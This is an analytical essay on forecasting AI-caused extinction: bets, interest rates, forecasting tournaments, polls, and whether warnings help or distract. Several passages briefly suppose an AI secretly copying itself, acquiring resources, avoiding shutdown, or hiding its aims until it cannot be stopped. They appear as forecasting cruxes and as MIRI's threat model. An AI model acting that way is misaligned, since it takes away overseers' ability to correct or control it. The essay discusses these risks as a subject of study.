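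Nobody else took the same offer for years, until Greg Colbourn accepted $250 in return for paying back $500 in 2030, as Caplan reported in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Colbourn had fewer years to use the money, so he needed to be more pessimistic than Yudkowsky for the bet to make sense. With six years left and a 2% interest rate, the break-even probability of extinction would be about 44%.

Colbourn also took €10,000 from someone who bet that AI would not kill everybody by the end of 2027. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he said that a smaller amount would not have had the same impact, and that he had offered to go up to $250,000. Commenters worried about how to guarantee repayment. This is hard because someone who expects to die soon has good reason to spend the money. If he sets aside enough to repay the debt, lending to him is safe, but he gains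 almost nothing from being paid first.

### When the result is disputed

Other bets replace extinction with an event that people would live to see. The astronomer Martin Rees offered one on Long Bets, a website for public wagers on the distant future. He predicted that one case of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties in the space of six months. Steven Pinker accepted in 2017, for $400, with the winnings going to charity. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which both men wrote though it lists only Rees as author, describes the bet.

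The wording was fairly careful. Ostertag writes in *All We Have Is Each Other* that Rees defined bioerror as an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment but not indirect deaths, and the highest official count would apply.

COVID-19 then caused far more than a million casualties, but Rees and Pinker still could not name a winner because Rees had excluded natural pandemics. The result depended on whether the virus had jumped from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In the first week of 2021 most experts thought it was natural, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees immediately agreed to wait for better evidence. By that June the laboratory theory had gained support, and they admitted that they might never settle the bet. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, wrote in the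 Spectator that he expected Rees to have to pay and thought this would be the wrong result.

People disputed the cause of the disaster, not its size, and a disaster involving AI could easily lead to the same dispute. If a terrorist releases a virus that he designed with a chatbot's help, people will disagree about whether AI caused the deaths. On the prediction site Manifold, one series of questions counts a disaster only if the AI acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* notes that a disaster doesn't count if the AI was following an authorised person's orders. The rule is clear, but investigators would need to find out what the orders were.

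Caplan tried a simpler solution in a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. As Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if such a change has plausibly happened in any year up to the end of 2044. Caplan decides what is plausible, so the bet works only between people who trust each other. Because Karnofsky wins either way, it also doesn't settle whether the change is for better or worse, which is the question that matters most here.

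In August 2026 five people agreed on a more objective test, described in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others will win $240,000 if American economic output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise they will lose $60,000 to the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound after a crash won't count.

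MacAskill's side breaks even at a probability of 20%, or somewhat more if money would matter less to them in such a rich world. The statistics should be easy to read, but they will mainly measure how fast AI changes the economy. Someone could sensibly bet on rapid growth whether they think superintelligence would be harmless or would kill everyone a year later.

### Interest rates and share prices

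How people save and invest can also reveal what they expect. Prediction markets don't help estimate the chance of extinction. A share that pays a dollar if everyone dies is worth almost nothing, however likely extinction is, because nobody could spend the dollar. Interest rates might be more useful, since they depend on how much people care about having money later.

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates whether people expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be dead in ten years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to make them very rich. In both cases borrowers must offer a higher rate to attract savings. The three economists thought long-term rates at the time were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome within thirty years.

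The size of the effect matters for judging Hubinger's figure. Suppose savers would accept a real rate of 2% if they felt sure of surviving, and that extinction is the only thing that worries them. To make up for his minimum of 10%, or about 1.05% a year, a saver would need this rate:

1.02 ÷ 0.9895 − 1 ≈ 3.1%

Interest rates move by a percentage point for many other reasons, including government borrowing, so this signal would be very hard to detect. A 90% chance of extinction within five years would require a rate of about 62%. Rates anywhere near normal are therefore good evidence that investors don't think extinction by 2030 is nearly certain, but investors could still agree with Hubinger. Fear and hope both push rates in the same direction, so a sharp rise could come from either.

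The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, asks people who fear doom whether they are "short the market", meaning that they have bet that share prices will fall. If they aren't, he suspects that they don't fully believe what they say.

A common reply is that short sellers profit only if prices fall while there is still time to spend the money. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, robot factories multiply for years before anybody dies. Share prices would probably soar for most of that time, ruining anyone who had bet against them well before the end. A worried person might reasonably buy shares in AI companies instead. This reply seems to answer Cowen's question about shares, but it is weaker against Chow and his colleagues, because somebody who expects either an economic boom or extinction could bet on rising interest rates and profit as soon as other investors began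 to agree.

That bet depends on other investors noticing in time, and they don't always. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, when the new coronavirus had killed about 2,000 people in China. Markets are usually hard to beat on questions that investors know well, but investors have no experience with extinction and little reason to study it, because a correct forecast earns nothing if others accept it only at the very end.

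Believing in a 10% risk shouldn't change most people's behaviour very much. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks why anyone would still pay into a pension. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% still sees a 90% chance of needing the money, so the pension loses only about a tenth of its expected value. Saving for 2050 would be much harder to explain in someone who claims to be 90% sure of dying by 2030.

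### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the organisation now called the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, who all answered the same questions. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams where the two groups could challenge each other. The organisers paid bonuses for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

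These were the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of extinction was about eight times as high as the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. If people are alive in 2101, the Brier scores would be 0.00001 for the superforecasters and 0.0009 for the experts, a difference that would mean very little.

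Some participants later complained that many of the others had hardly joined in. A few apparently gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Mistakes like that are worth looking for because scorers can find them before the deadline. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noticed that at least one superforecaster had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at exactly zero, and wondered whether this was only rounding. If it wasn't, only extinction could prove the forecast wrong, and then nobody would be left to score it.

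Skilled forecasters also disagree with one another. The Irish Times mentions a group of nine who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200. The superforecasters' 2.1% was for a different event and a deadline a century earlier, but the extra century probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Whether the better forecasters were less worried

The tournament had 172 questions, many with early deadlines. The organisers hoped to find out who was good at the short-term questions and then see what those people thought about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the answers to 38 of the questions were known by 2025.

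Almost everyone had underestimated AI. The tournament included three tests of language models and the question of when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
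| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though their forecasts weren't good either. Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they were. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on this question.

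The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both clearly beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the current trend.

People's accuracy on the near-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction. The results therefore give no grounds for dismissing the superforecasters' 0.38% as the work of bad forecasters, or for claiming that good forecasters are less worried. The institute says only that near-term accuracy is limited evidence about whose long-range estimates to believe.

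There is some reason to give the four AI questions more weight than the others, since they are closest to the subject and superforecasters who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its dangers. But all four results largely reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. They are a good reason to expect superintelligence sooner than the superforecasters did, but little reason to think it would kill anyone.

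Further questions have deadlines in 2030. On one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, sees another benefit in asking repeatedly. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he compares it to the surveys that have tracked economists' expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. With a long record, researchers could see how beliefs respond to events, though they could never use it to determine whose belief about extinction was right.

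### Finding questions that would change people's minds

The institute then brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The term covers extinction and some collapses from which humanity could never recover. All the concerned participants were experts in the field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

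The participants spent April and May 2023 looking for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. To see how such a question works, take somebody who puts the risk at 10%, with invented figures for the rest. She thinks there is a 20% chance that researchers will catch an AI secretly copying itself to other computers. If they do, she would raise her estimate to 26%, and if they don't, she would lower it to 6%. Her two possible estimates have to average out to her present one:

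0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%

The answer would change her forecast by an average of 6.4 percentage points, so the question is very informative for her. If her figures didn't average out to 10%, she would know that she had made a mistake.

One of the best cruxes the two groups found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. The change is small partly because a sceptic who starts at 0.12% and raises that estimate tenfold is still only at 1.2%.

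The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many of the sceptics therefore saw AI as a risk, but thought any disaster would take much longer, leaving people more time to prevent it. The speed of change is also the main disagreement about extinction by 2030, so questions about it may be more useful than another round of p(doom) estimates.

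McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. They asked which events would most change each person's estimate, then which earlier events would make those events more likely, and produced 75 questions. This can show which news would matter to whom. But people are still guessing how much their own estimates would change, and those who expect evidence to persuade them may find reasons to reject it when it comes.

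### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another method, reciprocal scoring, can give a score the same day. Each forecaster guesses what another group will say, and the organisers compare the guess with that group's actual median. If you guess that the superforecasters will say 1% and their median is 0.4%, your score is based on the difference.

The hope is that people will think hard about the evidence if they expect the other group to do the same. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. There is some evidence that people who are good at this make more accurate short-range forecasts.

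But a good score may only show that someone knows what other people think. In 1900 a physicist could have scored very well by predicting that other physicists would doubt that atoms had inner parts, without learning anything about atoms. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so those whose own estimates are near the median have an advantage. That could explain why people with low estimates tended to score well in a tournament where most participants thought extinction unlikely. The method is useful for making people consider the other side, but it can't show whether either side is right.

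### Forecasts of smaller disasters

In September 2026 the institute launched its newest project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models about disasters of many sizes. Tetlock is among those involved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that each forecast is the median answer of four leading models, which at the launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The models search and read web pages, then give a short explanation with each probability. They repeat this every week, according to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*.

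For the largest event, a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, the models gave these probabilities:

| Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% |
| End of 2050 | 6% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% |

After the first year, the estimated risk averages about 0.14% a year through the end of 2030, 14 times the first-year risk. When the institute asked the models to suppose that AI improves faster than expected over the next six months, their estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.7%.

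The institute's panel of human experts was less worried. In spring 2026 it put the chance of a similar catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. None of these figures is a forecast of extinction, which would have to be even less likely.

It is hard to know how far to trust the models. In July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's test of ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that nobody yet knows how quickly this skill declines as the questions become less ordinary. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened first. The four models' estimates for 2050 also vary widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%. And because the models search the web, they can repeat human estimates, as language models apparently did on the AI Impacts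 question.

The project's forecasts of smaller losses from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI may be its more useful part. Within a few years, people will be able to check whether the models overestimated or underestimated these risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's expert panel also considers financial losses from cybercrime and a smaller disaster caused by AI. Narayanan thinks that no tested method can produce a probability of extinction, but he advises the panel and calls it extremely valuable, according to the preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.

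The probability depends heavily on the threshold. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Those odds sound far more alarming than 0.47%, but they include much smaller harms. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or a comparable harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, so one bad computer worm might be enough.

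The dashboard's smaller thresholds have a similar complication, because an event reaches the same level with either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. An attack on banks could therefore count even if it killed nobody, and a run of expensive cyberattacks would wrongly look like progress towards mass death.

Harford thinks we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones. This works for some dangers, such as earthquakes. Seismologists count small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones will strike, because the same process causes both and the frequency falls in a regular way as the size increases. Suppose AI disasters followed a regular pattern too. If a disaster 100 times as deadly were 10 times as rare, then one that killed 830 million people, a tenth of humanity, would be about 900 times as rare as one that killed 1,000. If a disaster 100 times as deadly were instead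 100 times as rare, the larger disaster would be 830,000 times as rare. We would need a long record of AI disasters to tell which pattern was right, and we don't have one.

There is also little reason to think that the pattern would continue to extinction. Rees and Pinker agree that wars and pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that extreme events are more common than a bell curve would suggest, but killing the last few million people, scattered over islands and mountains, might still be much harder than killing the first billion. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to hide its aims until nobody can stop it, so, unlike with earthquakes, there might be no medium-sized disasters beforehand.

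Small disasters can also make large ones less likely, because people respond to them. If an AI kills 1,000 people in 2028 and governments then close the most dangerous projects, the deaths would be evidence that the technology is dangerous, but the closures might lower the chance of extinction. A forecaster who predicted that accident would deserve a good score for it but could still be badly wrong about what happens next.

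## Whether the warnings help, mislead or distract

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether public warnings help. Even a mistaken forecast of extinction can do good if it persuades a company to test its models more carefully, and a correct one can do harm if it convinces rival governments that they must build the technology first.

### From the staff letter to the White House accord

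The case that warnings prompt action rests largely on the order of events in 2026. Employees of AI companies published their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July, and Coxon and Hubinger spoke out in early September. That month Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban developing superintelligence, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman and Musk backed him. Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

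On 29 September President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Six days later the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk. The witnesses included people from the companies and people who had recently left them.

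But the attack on Hugging Face alone could explain much of this. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in the same week as Coxon's post, but it concerned the attack. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. OpenAI first paused some of its training in August, so Coxon cannot have prompted that pause.

The warnings probably deserve more credit for changing what people argued about. Amodei's title echoes the staff letter's, and the heads of rival companies had to say publicly whether they wanted AI to develop more slowly. By early October the debate had not produced a binding federal rule. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Trump vowed on the day he signed it never to "stifle" AI.

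A Hindustan Times report on the Vienna doomsday conference suggests that a warning can lead to useful action if it shows credible consequences and a way to prevent them. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer did both, because they identified gases that industry could replace. People still disagree about what would prevent extinction by AI, but an outside auditor is much easier to agree on. It would be a sensible response to the break-ins even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

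### What the polls show

To find out whether the warnings changed public opinion, we need polls that repeat a question word for word. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and it asked again that November. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* gives the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more results.

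| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell after the extinction statement of May 2023 and had started to rise again more than a year before Coxon resigned. The June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about four points, so even the six-point rise that spring could be partly chance. In another 2023 survey, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

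In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. If the warnings alone had caused the rise among liberals, concern among conservatives should have risen at least a little too, so party politics probably explains a good part of it. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) describes a similar split in June, three months before Coxon's post. Since 2023, the share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had risen from 46% to 56%, while the share of Republicans had fallen from 59% to 49%. The figure for all adults was 52% in both years.

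Two polls from later in September gave more dramatic results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 63% in Common Dreams' headline matches the total in a Politico survey of 2,064 adults, in which 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Neither result belongs in the same series as YouGov's, because it is easier to agree that AI could "threaten" survival than that it will end the human race, and a person can be very concerned about something they think unlikely. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers had hardly changed.

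British opinion shifted after the warnings of 2023. In 2016, 5% of Britons named robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, and YouGov (2023) found that this share rose suddenly by ten points after the May 2023 statement. But ChatGPT became famous in the same months, so the statement may not have been the main reason.

Many people who expect AI to cause human extinction do not seem to treat it as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters that ended in early June 2026. In that survey, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and about 2% did both. Because so few voters rank AI that high, the November midterm results would be poor evidence of what the public thinks about extinction.

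Some of these answers may not reflect settled beliefs. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) notes that 61% in the same survey thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two views are compatible, since a weaker AI could still help someone start a war, but they don't fit the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They think people avoid the thought of their own death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and cannot connect the warnings to their own lives. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote this ten months before Coxon's post, which reached far more people than most campaigns do. It is unclear whether those people will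 still be paying attention in a year.

### Whether alarm is good for business

Marcus thinks the people who called AGI imminent achieved the opposite of what they wanted. He argues that they gave AI companies free publicity, made them far more powerful than they deserved to be, and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. His main example is a dispute from early 2026, when Amodei would not let the US military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human supervision. According to Marcus, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then signed a contract with Altman that had weaker restrictions.

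Marcus doesn't measure any of these effects, and he says only that hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive. Investors also had a more ordinary reason to pay, because the companies' revenue was growing very fast. There is better evidence that warnings helped start the race. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but OpenAI's founders said they wanted to build AI more safely than others would.

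Some critics go further and suspect that the warnings are deliberate advertising. Véliz told The Irish Times that for some forecasters they "might be a marketing strategy, at least in part". The industry newsletter Big Technology argues that this would be terrible marketing, because the warnings encourage politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. It argues that whistleblowers themselves have more to gain, since they can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this does not make them wrong.

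A British poll gives this reply some support. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four adults told the polling firm Opinium that the warnings had made them use AI less or stop, which a company trying to sell subscriptions would not want. Among people aged 18 to 34, about a third said so. Most of those who changed their habits had only cut down, and people's accounts of their own habits are often inaccurate.

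Investors apparently remained interested after Coxon's post. Three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. This does not show that the warnings helped, since investors may have ignored them.

Warnings could also put off customers while attracting governments. The Hindustan Times report says that repeated claims about AI crippling vital infrastructure have convinced people that AI would give a country an overwhelming strategic advantage. Warnings can have this effect even if everyone who gives them is sincere. Warnings about hacking and weapons are more likely to attract governments than warnings about extinction, because a government has little use for a system that would kill its own citizens too. Extinction warnings would attract only governments that believed AI was powerful enough to win a war but doubted that they could lose control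 of it.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. That year, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that the real dangers were harms such as wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance and deepfake pornography. In September 2026 Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", as quoted in *Prospect*. She said reporters treat people inside the industry as authorities, whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and put its critics in a "sceptics box". She wants many other kinds of expertise to counter the companies' power.

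In *Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, Khlaaf argued that officials had concentrated on whether AI might help somebody build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and to choose targets, but this was discussed far less. If she is right, the distraction is among the people who write the rules, so polls of the general public would not detect it.

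*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the *Nature* editorial, appeals to the basic risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. That justifies paying some attention to extinction, but it doesn't determine how much of its time a newspaper or a parliament should spend on it.

The best direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants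 then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and slightly raised the rating for immediate harms. In the second, people who had read the extinction headlines rated immediate harms as less serious, by 0.42 points out of ten. This result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 Americans, was partly meant to check such results, and it showed no drop. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

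*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Her experiments measured what people thought immediately after reading five headlines. They could not show what happens when the subject fills the news for a month, or when a committee with time for one bill has to choose between addressing extinction risk and deepfakes. They are good evidence against the idea that people can worry about only one thing at a time, but they have little bearing on Khlaaf's argument.

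The Quinnipiac poll suggests that even the alarm of September 2026 did not make people forget about human misuse of AI. When asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Some researchers doubt that the two kinds of danger are separate. Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, told the reporter covering the Vienna conference that he worries most about AI making mass surveillance and inequality worse. His research suggests that societies rarely collapse from a single cause. If so, work on present harms could also make a larger disaster less likely, though it might not help against a superintelligence trying to get rid of people.

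### Pensions, children and an attack

Some people have already changed their plans. Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he was not putting money into a pension because he didn't expect the world to be around. His public argument has no deadline, but his decision not to save implies one. If he is wrong, he can start saving later, but someone who puts off having children for ten years may no longer be able to have them.

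Surveys about climate change give some idea of how many people might consider not having children because they fear AI. In 2021 Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and about four in ten said climate change made them hesitant to have children. People who hesitate may still have children, and fear of AI may affect people differently. Véliz also worries that frightened people may become paralysed, or give more power to those who promise safety but don't deserve that power.

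In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Shapira, who belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, said on his podcast that the attacker had joined the group's online chat and written about 30 messages. As Shapira remembered it, the man had hinted that he might take matters into his own hands, and other members had told him clearly that the group did not do that. Someone reportedly fired a gun at or near the house soon afterwards. Shapira called both acts "extremely unacceptable".

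His guest, the investor Steven Balik, blamed the rhetoric of people like Yudkowsky, who had written in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Shapira answered that Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce an international treaty, not giving private individuals permission to attack anyone. Shapira is right about the article, but a reader who believes that everyone is about to die, and that nothing lawful will help, may not care about the distinction. Although one attack cannot show how common such readers are, it gives campaigners a strong reason to tell frightened people what they can usefully do.

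### False alarms and missed dates

Marcus's fear that people will stop listening has some support from research on tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people where false alarms were more common by one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas. The likely reason is that residents had learned to ignore the sirens.

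Other studies have not found this effect. Dow and Cutter (1998) questioned people in South Carolina after two hurricane warnings in one summer and found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they evacuated. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual rate of false tornado alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents took shelter. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

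Storm warnings may be a poor guide to warnings about AI. Everybody knows tornadoes exist, and a storm that misses one town often hits another nearby, so a false alarm can look like a narrow escape. People who hear that AI could end the world by 2030 have no similar experience to draw on if nothing happens.

Psychologists long thought that committed believers become more convinced when a prediction fails. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago woman who said that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the group grew more convinced and began eagerly seeking converts. The story became a standard example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with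 the facts.

Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), after studying newly unsealed archival papers. He found that the group had sought converts well before the date, that Martin later recanted, and that the group soon broke up. The researchers had also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped cause the book's climactic events. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims were false and that the researchers knew it.

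This removes the most famous evidence that failed predictions make believers more certain, but it doesn't show that believers always give up. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, many left the movement, but others decided that the date had been right and that the event had taken place in heaven. Some of them went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

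If everyone were still alive in January 2031, people who have worked on AI safety for years would have less to explain than Miller's followers did, because many of them never accepted Coxon's deadline and their arguments about misalignment do not depend on it. Voters who remember only "by the end of the decade" would have much more reason to lose interest, but campaigners would still need their support if the AI systems of 2031 were more dangerous than those of 2026.
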